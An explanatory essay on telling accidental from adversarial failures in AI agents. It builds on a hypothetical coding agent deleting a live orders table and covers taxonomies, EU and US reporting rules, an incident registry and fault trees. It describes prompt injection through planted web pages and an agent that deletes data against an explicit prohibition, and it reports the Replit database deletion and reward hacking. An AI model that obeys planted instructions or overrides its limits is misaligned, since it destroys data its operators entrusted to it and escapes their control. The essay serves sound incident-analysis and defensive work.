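# Classifying accidental and adversarial failures in networked and autonomous AI systems

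## What separates an accident from an attack

Safety and security engineers usually classify failures by cause, and one basic distinction is between accidents and attacks. A failure is accidental if nobody triggered it to cause harm or gain an advantage, as when a disk wears out or a programmer mistypes a file name. It is adversarial if someone triggered it to make the system fail or serve them. Engineers drew this distinction for aircraft, power stations and computer networks before they applied it to artificial intelligence (AI).

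The distinction between an accident and an attack is harder to apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. For example, a program that logs in to a database, runs a query, reads the error message and tries something else is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains how to query the database is not.

In a hypothetical case, a company gives its engineers a coding agent that runs commands, reads web pages, and reads the descriptions of tools the engineers have installed so that it can use them. The agent can reach the company's live database, which holds customers' orders and has a backup. An engineer asks the agent to clear out old test records. A configuration file gives the address of the live database instead of that of a test copy, and the agent deletes a table of real orders.

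### Fault, failure and what lies between

Five words cover most of what happened.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The system stops doing what it should, or does what it should not | The agent deletes real orders |
| Fault | The defect or condition that leads to a failure | The wrong address in the configuration file |
| Weakness | A property of the system that lets a trigger cause a failure, whether or not anyone exploits it | The agent's login can delete live tables without anyone's approval |
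| Trigger | The event or input that turns a weakness into a failure | The request to clear out test records |
| Hazard | A state of the system or its surroundings from which harm can follow | An agent that can delete tables has a connection to live data |

The wrong address may have sat in the file for weeks without effect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls such a fault dormant until some input activates it. The fault then produces an error, meaning that part of the system's state is wrong. A failure follows only if the error reaches the service that users receive. When the agent has connected to the live database but has not yet sent the command, there is an error but no failure. If the agent then sends the command and the backup works, the company has had a failure but has lost very little.

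Industrial safety uses the same two-part structure of a dormant fault and a later trigger. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides, Lundteigen and Rausand stress that a past mistake in design or installation leads to a failure only when some condition triggers it. However, they take the word "fault" from an electrotechnical vocabulary, where it means the state of an item that can no longer do its job, so their "fault" comes after the failure. Definitions of "hazard" vary as well. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* gives the definition in the industrial standard IEC 61511 as a potential source of damage, which would cover the agent's login on its own.

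People can disagree about whether a system failed. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds, so a valve that takes 16 seconds has failed. Coding agents rarely have such a precise requirement. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's intended function, and they allow that a system can meet its written specification and still fail because the specification was wrong. An agent that follows a careless request exactly may have failed in this sense.

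### Malice and intent

An investigator still can't tell from this whether the deletion was an accident. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values, and find 31 of the 256 conceivable combinations likely. The viewpoint called "objective" separates malicious faults, which a person introduces to do harm, from non-malicious ones. The one called "intent" separates mistakes, which a person makes unknowingly, from bad decisions, which a person makes deliberately and which turn out to be wrong.

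The taxonomy distinguishes deliberate from non-deliberate faults only among the non-malicious ones, since an act that aims at harm is always deliberate. A large share of non-malicious faults are also deliberate, so finding that somebody acted on purpose does little to distinguish an attack from an accident. The investigator also has to find out what the act was meant to achieve.

Suppose the company requires engineers to try every clean-up command on a copy of the database first, and the engineer knowingly skips this check to save ten minutes. The loss of the orders is still an accident, because she gained nothing from the failure itself. Avižienis and colleagues describe operators who break a procedure without realising what damage may follow, and designers who leave out protection to save money or preserve performance. People often recognise such decisions as faults only after the system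 has failed.

Calling a failure an accident can also make the people involved look more competent than they were. Some harmful mistakes come from people who lack the competence for the work. Avižienis and colleagues class these as incompetence faults, separate from accidental ones, and add that it may take a board of inquiry or a court to tell the two apart.

Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, grade the human role in a failure on four levels: accidental (nobody could reasonably have foreseen it), negligent (somebody could have), intentional without malice, and malicious. They code one incident, in which a screen at a launch party showed the locations and identities of Uber users, as intentional. On this scale the skipped check probably counts as negligent, although Avižienis and colleagues would call it deliberate because they classify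 by whether the engineer meant the act, not whether she meant the failure. An incident form with a box marked "deliberate" needs to define which of these the word refers to, or two careful people will fill it in differently.

### Attacks on systems that work

An attack can succeed even when every component works as designed. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts failures into intentional and unintentional ones. It lists eleven attacks, seven of which break no traditional rule about access or authorisation. In one of the seven, the attacker adds noise to an X-ray image, which changes the model's reading from normal to abnormal. The attacker can submit the image as any other user would, without stealing a password.

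The altered X-ray is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model misreads it. The change can be very small, and it can be physical, such as specially printed eyewear that fools a facial recognition system. Siva Kumar and colleagues also list the confusingly named "natural adversarial examples", inputs on which a model fails although no attacker has altered them, and rightly class them as unintended failures.

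For a coding agent, the more immediate danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where an AI model will read it, to get the model to follow it as an instruction. The attacker can put the text in a web page or a tool's description and may never log in to anything. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a demonstration on Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, in which planted text led the model to produce links that would send the user's chat history to an attacker's server if clicked.

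Such a system still has a fault. In the 2004 taxonomy, a vulnerability is an internal fault that lets something outside the system do damage, and an attack usually depends on one that already exists. The company's agent reads web pages as the company intended, and nothing in it has broken, but its design still has a weakness.

Classifying failures by intent assumes that someone can find out what the person who triggered the failure wanted. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users, began posting racist messages within hours of its release in 2016. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this as a poisoning attack, in which an attacker contaminates the data that a system learns from. Scott and Yampolskiy classify it as accidental. Qi and colleagues use it to illustrate a grey area, because casual users may feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for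 amusement. If a failure is adversarial whenever a person wanted the system to fail, Siva Kumar and colleagues have the stronger case, at least for the users who set out to corrupt Tay, even if they did so for amusement. But their label depends on the users' motives, which nobody can determine from the chatbot's output.

### Why safety and security grew apart

Engineers have mostly divided accidents and attacks between two professions. Safety engineers deal with harm that arises without an adversary, and security engineers deal with harm caused by one. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with two ways of detecting altered messages, which rest on different assumptions about who or what alters them. In the first, the sender computes a checksum, a short number derived from the message, and sends it along. The receiver repeats the calculation, and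 if noise on the line has changed the message, the numbers will almost certainly disagree. This doesn't work against an adversary, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. A message authentication code can detect such tampering because it also depends on a secret key that the adversary lacks.

Institutions came to handle safety and security separately, in line with the different assumptions behind each. Qi and colleagues describe aviation safety as rules for the aircraft and how crews operate it, and aviation security as measures such as screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. In nuclear diplomacy, the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in its own systems. The separation has also caused problems. Medical device makers already worked under a risk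 management framework for safety, but in 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity.

Not everyone uses "safety" and "security" in this way. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 International AI Safety Report includes malicious use under "safety". Qi and colleagues define safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. Under these definitions, an instruction planted in a web page leads to a security failure when the agent obeys it and a safety failure when customers lose their orders. Readers can therefore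 infer little from the label "safety incident" about whether there was an attack.

Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* that neither safety nor security means reliability. An agent that carries out every command without error, including one to delete the orders, is reliable but unsafe.

### Chance, design and an opponent

Safety engineers divide the causes of failure into random and systematic. Lundteigen and Rausand take the definitions from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, and engineers can give it a failure rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from some cause, such as an error in the specification or the code, and only a change to the design, the procedures or the like will remove it. Software does not wear out,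 so an agent's own errors are almost all systematic. But Lundteigen and Rausand accept that a systematic failure is arguably random too if the condition that triggers it occurs at random. This lets safety engineers assign a probability to a software error.

An adversary spoils the calculation by choosing the condition. Write *L(x)* for the loss that an input *x* causes. Safety work tries to make the average loss small over the inputs that ordinary use produces:

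minimise E[*L(x)*], with *x* drawn from ordinary use.

Security work tries to make the worst loss small over everything an attacker could supply:

minimise max *L(x)*, with *x* ranging over the attacker's options.

Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs by chance once in a million tries may occur every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. Suppose that one request in a million has a wording that makes the agent delete live tables, and that the agent handles a thousand requests a day. Ordinary use will produce that wording about once every thousand days, or just under three years. An attacker who knows the wording and can get it in front of the agent could cause the deletion immediately. If the company blocks that wording, the attacker will look for another, and the past failure rate is a poor guide to what they will find.

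Evidence therefore does not carry over well from one field to the other. A million harmless test requests can provide strong evidence about accidents but little about attackers. Similarly, a defence that fails against an attack may still be useful against accidents. Qi and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still gave substantial protection against ordinary image corruption.

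### Three ways to lose the same orders

The company's orders can disappear in three ways, and the database's own log might show the same command each time.

The agent can make an error, as it did with the wrong address in the configuration file. Nobody intended the engineer's request to destroy anything, so the failure is accidental, regardless of how one judges the person who wrote the file.

The agent can also follow instructions planted by a stranger. For example, it might look up an error message and open a page that seems to explain the error but also tells coding agents to reset any database they can reach. Because someone planted that instruction to cause resets, the failure is adversarial, even if that person had never heard of this company.

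An agent can also knowingly exceed its task. Suppose the engineer asks it to free some storage space but leave the live database alone. The agent repeats the prohibition in its working notes, then deletes the orders anyway because that frees the most space. No outsider was involved, so this is not a third-party attack. It also fits poorly as a "mistake", which in the 2004 sense is an action the person responsible is not aware of, because the agent's notes mention the limit. The closest case is the engineer who skipped the check, which was also deliberate and without malice, but here the system made the decision. A serious case of this kind is a control incident, a significant action by an AI agent that breaches its limits and that neither its operator nor an adversary directed. Avižienis and colleagues considered the objectives and intent of developers and of the people who interact with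 a system, and their fault classes have no obvious place for such an incident.

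## Choosing the labels and what each one decides

When the company discovers that a table of orders is gone, someone has to decide whom to call before anyone knows the cause. If the deletion looks like an attack, the security team will revoke the agent's credentials, save the logs and look for other systems the attacker may have reached. If it looks like an accident, the engineers who run the database will restore the backup and correct the configuration file. If they mistake an attack for an accident, the agent could delete the restored orders after opening the same web page with instructions to do so, and the engineers may overwrite the evidence by cleaning up quickly.

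The label also affects which fix the company chooses. Correcting the wrong address removes one fault, but it does nothing about planted instructions or an agent that ignores a limit. The company could protect itself in all three cases by taking away the agent's ability to delete live tables, but it may never consider this if it has filed the incident under "configuration error".

The remaining decision is whether the company, or the vendor of its AI model, must report the failure to anyone. The label matters less for this decision in Europe than one might expect, and more in the United States.

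### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used by employers, lenders or operators of critical infrastructure. Article 15 covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 covers "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance, for example through poisoned training data or adversarial examples.

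A backup would help recover the orders after any of the three deletions, but paragraph 5 also requires the developer to take measures to prevent and detect attacks where appropriate.

Some cases fit neither paragraph well. An employee who uses a valid login to make the agent destroy data is arguably not an unauthorised third party. An agent that knowingly exceeds its task isn't a third party, so paragraph 4 fits better, provided a decision to break an instruction counts as an "error" or "inconsistency". Article 15 doesn't settle either question.

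The Act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, doesn't depend on intent. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the Commission's draft guidance, which lists the harms that qualify: death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. If a high-risk medical system contributes to a patient's death, the incident is serious whether a sensor failed or an attacker tampered with the training data. The provider therefore needs to establish what harm occurred and whether the system caused it, and can investigate motive later.

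Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2027 or 2028 as the start for high-risk systems as a whole. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

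The start date of the reporting duty is less clear. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, is not in the delayed sections. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), published before the Omnibus, gave the start date as August 2026. However, Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Pinsent Masons (2026), writing before the Omnibus was law, also counted incident reporting among the high-risk duties. It seems likely that nobody will owe an Article 73 report before December 2027, but a provider whose system has injured someone would be unwise to rely on that inference without legal advice.

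Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", already have a similar duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires these providers to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Omnibus did not postpone this duty, and National Law Review warns organisations not to treat the new law as a general pause.

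In the running example, any Article 55 duty would fall on the model's vendor, since the company only uses the model. Losing one table of orders that has a backup is probably not a serious incident anyway. If the company were a bank, it would also have to consider the EU's separate rules on digital resilience. According to A&O Shearman, financial firms must report major computing incidents under those rules, and the draft guidance requires an additional AI Act report only where fundamental rights are involved, as with discriminatory loan decisions.

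### Who must report in the United States

American reporting rules are narrower and depend more on whether an incident counts as a cyber incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* covers a form that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised in November 2026. The form includes a question about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, none of which describes a wrong address in a configuration file.

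Only federal civilian agencies currently have to report incidents to CISA. A pending rule would extend the duty to many operators of critical infrastructure, who would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing a qualifying cyber incident has occurred. If an operator first mistakes an attack for an ordinary malfunction, the 72-hour period might start late, and the operator would need to show that its first belief was reasonable.

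Companies may also dislike the labels. Slides hosted by NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe words such as "accident" and "failure" as politically difficult. The slides are about the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms. The records that help a company make a safer product can also serve as evidence in a product liability claim. The European Commission has tried to reduce fear of liability by making clear, as act legal notes, that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

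### NIST's two proposed parts

NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, has so far dealt with cybersecurity incidents. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) places AI within the guide's scope when an AI system is the victim or target. On 2 November 2026, NIST published a report on a May workshop attended by more than 400 people. The announcement of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), uses the current US administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

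According to the trade publication MeriTalk, NIST came out of the workshop with a plan to update SP 800-61. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines and expects the scope to change as it receives comments.

In NIST's slides for the workshop, the first line of work concerns attacks on AI and the second concerns harm from misuse and malfunction. This differs from dividing attacks from accidents, because misuse can be deliberate. The planted web page would presumably belong in Part A because someone attacked the company's agent. The wrong address would belong in Part B. If a resentful employee ordered the agent to delete the orders, that would probably belong in Part B too. A team that reads "Part B" as "accident" would then look for a fault in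 the system when it should be investigating the employee.

ExecutiveGov reports that an agent may have access to several tools and connected services, so isolating one computer may not stop it. Workshop participants proposed containment based on what the agent has permission to do, and they wanted consistent terms for classifying incidents. They also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk. The company would therefore do well to cut off the agent's access before choosing the label.

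Labels also affect voluntary reporting. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued guidance on control incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance's definition of these incidents excludes actions that an adversary caused through prompt injection. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents, but sharing details of control incidents is voluntary.

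### Microsoft and Harvard's two lists

Attempts to sort AI failures by intent predate this guidance. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard wanted to give engineers, incident responders and lawyers a shared vocabulary. They had noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to interpret machine learning failures as familiar attacks such as data theft. After trying out a first version with Microsoft teams and 23 outside partners, they settled on a list of the eleven attacks and a list of six unintended failures.

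Stop signs appear in the lists of both intentional and unintended failures. The intentional list includes a street sign classifier with a hidden backdoor, which read stop signs as speed limits only when someone had put a special sticker on them. The unintended list includes incomplete testing, meaning that developers haven't tried the system under realistic conditions. Its example is a stop sign that the wind has knocked down, which a driverless car is more likely to encounter than a sign an attacker has subtly altered. The car may fail to stop in either case, but a developer could prevent the backdoor failure by checking who trained the model, and would need better road tests to find the problem with fallen signs.

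Other intentional failures involve corrupting a model's training data or stealing the model. In one experiment, researchers corrupted 8% of the training data for a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin, which changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients. In another, researchers copied a credit risk model in less than ten minutes by sending it 1,150 queries. The original model still worked normally, so a team that watches only for wrong outputs would have missed the theft.

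The unintended list includes reward hacking, in which a system that learns from rewards exploits a gap between the reward its designers specified and the result they wanted. The system may pursue its score effectively, but no person tried to subvert it. NIST's workshop slides still listed reward hacking under malfunction seven years later. Side effects are a separate entry. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way because the vase doesn't affect its reward.

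Natural adversarial examples are also on the unintended list. Researchers find them by searching for ordinary inputs that a model gets wrong. But if someone uses the same kind of search to find an unaltered photograph that a content filter misreads, then uploads it to get past the filter, the failure is intentional. The image and the model's error are the same in both cases, so we can't determine the label from the input alone.

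The unintended list is also broader than its definition, and in practice it covers any failure that happens without an attacker. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintentional failure as one with a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This describes reward hacking well, but the list also includes an image classifier that performs badly in fog, even though its wrong answers aren't formally correct.

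The two lists also record different facts. For each attack, Siva Kumar and colleagues record details such as whether it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability and how much the attacker must know about the model. Every unintended failure has the same entry, "safety of the system". An investigator therefore learns much more from the scheme after deciding that there was an attack than before.

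Microsoft used the scheme to have its machine learning engineers assess threats before deployment and to give its incident responders a standard way to classify weaknesses. However, the lists are out of date for AI agents. They have no entry for prompt injection. In the closest attacks listed, the attacker submits a crafted query, whereas in prompt injection an engineer's innocent question can lead a coding agent to a page the attacker planted. The lists also omit failures in which a system breaks a limit someone has given it in plain words.

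### Adding more dimensions

Classifying failures only by intent leaves out much of what a repair team needs. Besides four levels of human intent, Scott and Yampolskiy record who was harmed and how, how hard the failure would have been to prevent, and the stage at which the problem entered the product's life, from original concept to retirement. They classify the failure of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, as negligent, physically harmful to individuals, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced in design, development and operation. An engineer can already tell from this entry which decisions to review.

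A failure can also have more than one label for its cause. During the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% for 36 minutes. Scott and Yampolskiy label it both accidental and malicious, because automated trading programs were unprepared for large trades that others had placed strategically. A form that allowed only one cause would have left out one of these labels.

They admit that judgements about intent and preventability vary from person to person, and their own entries show this. They label the Tay chatbot's failure accidental, and so unforeseeable, but also rate it preventable with some difficulty. It is hard to see how Microsoft could have prevented something it could not have foreseen. A more serious problem for agents is that the scale measures only human intent. If an agent itself decided to exceed its task, the entry would record the intent of the engineer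 who gave it the task.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks, records who or what acted separately from whether the act was intended. A coder can therefore record an AI system as the actor without first finding a person to blame. The repository also sorts risks by subject. In slides that Neil Thompson of MIT presented at the workshop, which NIST hosts, "malicious actors and misuse" is one domain, while misalignment and risks from interacting agents come under system safety and failures.

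Two fields may still not be enough. The agent acts both when it follows the stranger's planted instruction and when it overrides the engineer's limit, but the intent is the stranger's in the first case and the agent's own, if "intent" is the right word, in the second. Unless the coder has a rule about whose intent counts, both cases could be labeled "AI, intentional". Recording who gave the instruction would remove the ambiguity.

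### What 487 agent incidents can show

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, apply separate labels to 487 real cases. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, found 602 candidates disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, and merged 115 duplicates. Each case needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that established the event. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked them all but could see the first's answers, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree.

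One field in the registry gives the causal role. The agent itself acted in 380 records, and in 69 the AI system was the target. In another 36, a person acted on what a system had produced. A separate field records real harm, which requires that an actual party suffered a consequence. The field for the route of disclosure has four values:

| How the case came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
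| Attack or attempted attack "in the wild" | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no trigger from an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a weakness, or of a concrete threat, in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Two incidents from 2025 show why Kumar and colleagues keep harm separate. In July, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, although its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Someone lost real data, and the account mentions no attacker. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. The attack worked on a live product, but nobody documented harm to a customer. A count of "agent incidents" would give the two the same weight.

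About 95% of the safety failures in the table did real harm, against 1% of the responsible disclosures. Much of this difference comes from how cases enter the registry. An accident usually becomes public because somebody has lost something, and few people report an agent that nearly deleted a database table. Responsible disclosure exists so that a vendor can repair a weakness before anyone exploits it. The percentages therefore don't show that accidents are far more dangerous than security weaknesses.

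No one knows how many agents were running or how many tasks they completed safely, so there is no denominator for calculating a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues say that their counts do not estimate how common failures are, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works.

The results depend a good deal on the choice of sources. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but the figure is 40% without the ten websites that contributed the most records. The share involving harm also rises with autonomy, from 8% for simple assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems, but the autonomous group contains a larger share of accidents and real attacks, which nearly always involve harm whatever the system. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full set of records for the mix of disclosure routes, the figures for the four levels of autonomy were 42%,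 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. Even these adjusted figures deserve little weight, because some of the groups behind them contain only one or two cases.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a test suite for AI agents, contains 1,054 cases, each of which hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. An agent could pass every case and still delete the orders because of a wrong address. The 92 safety failures, which include destructive commands and unrequested publications, suggest ideas for tests that involve no attacker. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. This finding does not obviously favour such products, because it concerns failures that attack tests miss.

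Three of the scheme's four disclosure routes describe how a case became public, but the fourth, "safety failure", describes its cause. So a researcher who discovers in a laboratory that an agent deletes files unprompted could reasonably choose either "safety failure" or "demonstration". A company's own incident form should include a direct question about the cause.

### A sheet with five questions

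The company can avoid most of these problems by answering five questions before choosing a summary label. The table below applies this approach to the three deletions.

| Question | Wrong address | Planted web page | Limit ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the trigger, and what did they want? | The engineer, who wanted to clear out test records | A stranger, who wanted agents to reset databases | The engineer, who wanted more storage space |
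| Which weakness did it use? | The agent's login can delete live tables without approval | The agent follows instructions in web pages, and its login can delete live tables | Only the engineer's words kept the agent away from live tables |
| Who instructed the action? | The engineer asked for a deletion, but of other records | The stranger | Nobody, and the engineer had forbidden it |
| Who carried it out? | The agent | The agent | The agent |
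| Was the harm real? | Yes, if orders are lost for good or customers are affected | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The first answer separates the attack from the other two deletions. The company can use it to decide whether to bring in the security team and whether to warn others, since agents at many companies may read a stranger's web page. The first and third deletions both count as accidental under this answer, so the company needs the third answer to tell them apart. If an agent deletes what it believes to be test records, the company should give it the correct address. If it deletes something it has just noted it must not touch, the company should impose restrictions that do not depend on the agent's cooperation and inform the vendor of its model.

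The second answer determines what to repair, so it should name something the company can change, which "the agent made a mistake" does not. The login appears in two of the answers and is an underlying cause in the third, so requiring a person to approve any deletion from a live table would have given the company a chance to stop all three.

The fourth answer is the same throughout, so it doesn't help distinguish accident from attack. It still matters for containment, because the company has to revoke the access of whatever carried out the deletion. If the stranger had logged in and deleted the table personally, suspending the agent would have been pointless.

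The fifth separates a demonstration from a loss. Suppose a security researcher plants the same web page and shows that the agent will obey it, using a copy of the database with invented orders. The failure is still adversarial, since the researcher wanted the system to fail, and the weakness needs the same repair. But no real orders were lost, so the company shouldn't count the case as harm when it reports to its board.

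Some answers will be missing at first. Investigators may learn from the log within minutes that the agent sent the command, but need weeks to find out where the instruction came from. Kumar and colleagues mark a fact as unknown when their sources don't establish it, and the company should do the same. Otherwise, people may read a blank motive field as "accident" only because nobody has found an attacker yet.

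## Adding attacks to a fault tree

The incident sheet helps after the orders are gone. Before the company lets its engineers use the agent, it needs to know which safeguard would prevent the most losses for the money. Safety engineers often approach such questions with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the combinations of smaller events that cause it. Security engineers use attack trees, which break down an attacker's goal in the same way. The two diagrams are so similar that researchers have combined them in several ways. The diagrams are fairly easy to combine, but their probabilities are harder because attackers, unlike worn-out disks, choose what to do next.

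### Building a fault tree

In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga trace the method to Bell Labs in the 1960s, where engineers used it to analyse a ballistic missile. The analyst starts with the top event, the failure they want to explain. They write its direct causes underneath, then the causes of those causes, and stop at basic events, which they don't break down further. A basic event is typically the failure of a single component.

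Gates connect the levels of the tree. The event above an AND gate occurs only if every event below it occurs, while under an OR gate one is enough. Some trees also use a voting gate, which requires a set number of its inputs, such as any two of three, but an analyst can always rewrite it with AND and OR gates.

For the coding agent, the top event is that the company permanently loses orders. If we leave attackers out for now, three things have to happen in the same session: the agent can reach the login for the live database, it makes an error that would delete orders, and the backup fails. The tree therefore has one AND gate and three basic events.

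An analyst can learn a good deal from a fault tree before putting any numbers on it. A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would leave a set that no longer causes the top event. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer with two processors, three memory units, one power supply and one bus, which carries data between the parts. The computer can survive the loss of one processor or one memory unit. If we ignore the condition that somebody is using the computer at the time, the minimal cut sets are the bus alone, the power supply alone, both processors, and any two memory units. All three memory units also form a cut set, but not a minimal one. The power supply is a minimal cut set by itself because both processors depend on it, so the second processor gives no protection against a power failure.

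So far, the agent's tree has one minimal cut set, which contains all three events. If the company could reliably prevent any one of them, it would prevent the loss.

### Probabilities and independence

To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst gives each basic event a probability and works upwards. The simplest formulas assume that the events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of another. For an AND gate, the analyst multiplies:

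P(all occur) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

For an OR gate, it is easier to calculate the chance that nothing happens and subtract it from one:

P(at least one occurs) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

In one of Ruijters and Stoelinga's examples, an AND gate joins events with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.012. An OR gate then joins this result to another event with a probability of 0.1, which gives 0.1108. Adding the two probabilities would give 0.112, which is close. Analysts often add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets like this, but the sum is only accurate when failures are rare. Ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each would add up to 1, but the true probability is 0.65.

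As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the company's agent can reach the live login in 20% of sessions, that it makes an error that would delete orders in 1% of sessions, and that the backup fails 5% of the time. The probability of a permanent loss is then 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000 sessions. The 1% figure is valid only if the requests that trigger the agent's errors arrive at random.

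Assuming independence can cause much larger errors than simple addition. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event, with a probability of 0.1. The right answer is 0.1, but multiplication gives 0.01. A similar error could occur if the company bought a second backup that also fails 5% of the time. Multiplication gives a 1 in 400 chance that both fail together. But if both copies are in the same cloud account, one expired payment card could remove them together, and the second copy might add very little protection.

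Engineers call this a common cause failure. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that no automated method can find a common cause from the tree alone, because the cause is outside the tree. Someone who knows the system has to ask what the events in each cut set share, then add the shared cause as a new basic event.

### What an attack tree measures

The first published attack tree adapted this method. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013), Weiss drew "threat logic trees" in 1991, and Salter and colleagues first used the name "attack tree" in 1998. The best-known account, *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), uses the example of breaking into a safe.

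The attacker's goal, an open safe, goes at the top. Four alternatives go underneath: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Some steps need an AND gate. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, for instance, the attacker must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say it.

Schneier labels the leaves of this tree with properties such as whether the step is possible, whether it needs special equipment, and what it costs, rather than with failure rates. Costs combine differently from probabilities. The analyst adds them at an AND gate, since the attacker has to pay for every step, and takes the lowest at an OR gate, since the attacker needs only one route.

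Comparing the costs of different attacks lets the owner test a defence before paying for it. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner paid that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker would switch to threats at that price. The cheapest-route rule is based on the assumption that attackers adapt, which is absent from a standard fault tree.

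The right numbers also depend on the attacker. Schneier suggests that organised criminals may spend a lot of money and risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. An analyst can therefore use one tree for several kinds of attacker by ignoring the branches that each kind would avoid.

Attack trees can also include probabilities, but these need more care. Schneier lists the chance that an attack succeeds separately from the likelihood that anyone tries it. Kordy and colleagues note that analysts can calculate simple properties such as cost, time and skill by working up from the leaves, while probabilities require further assumptions, for example that all the leaves are independent.

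An OR gate can mean different things in a fault tree and an attack tree. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, a survey of fourteen methods, explain that a fault tree combines the probabilities of all the inputs, while an attack tree takes the highest. For two independent events with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the fault tree gives 0.44 and the attack tree gives 0.3. Both can be right, because two components can fail independently, while an attacker who has time for only one attempt will pick the attack more likely to succeed.

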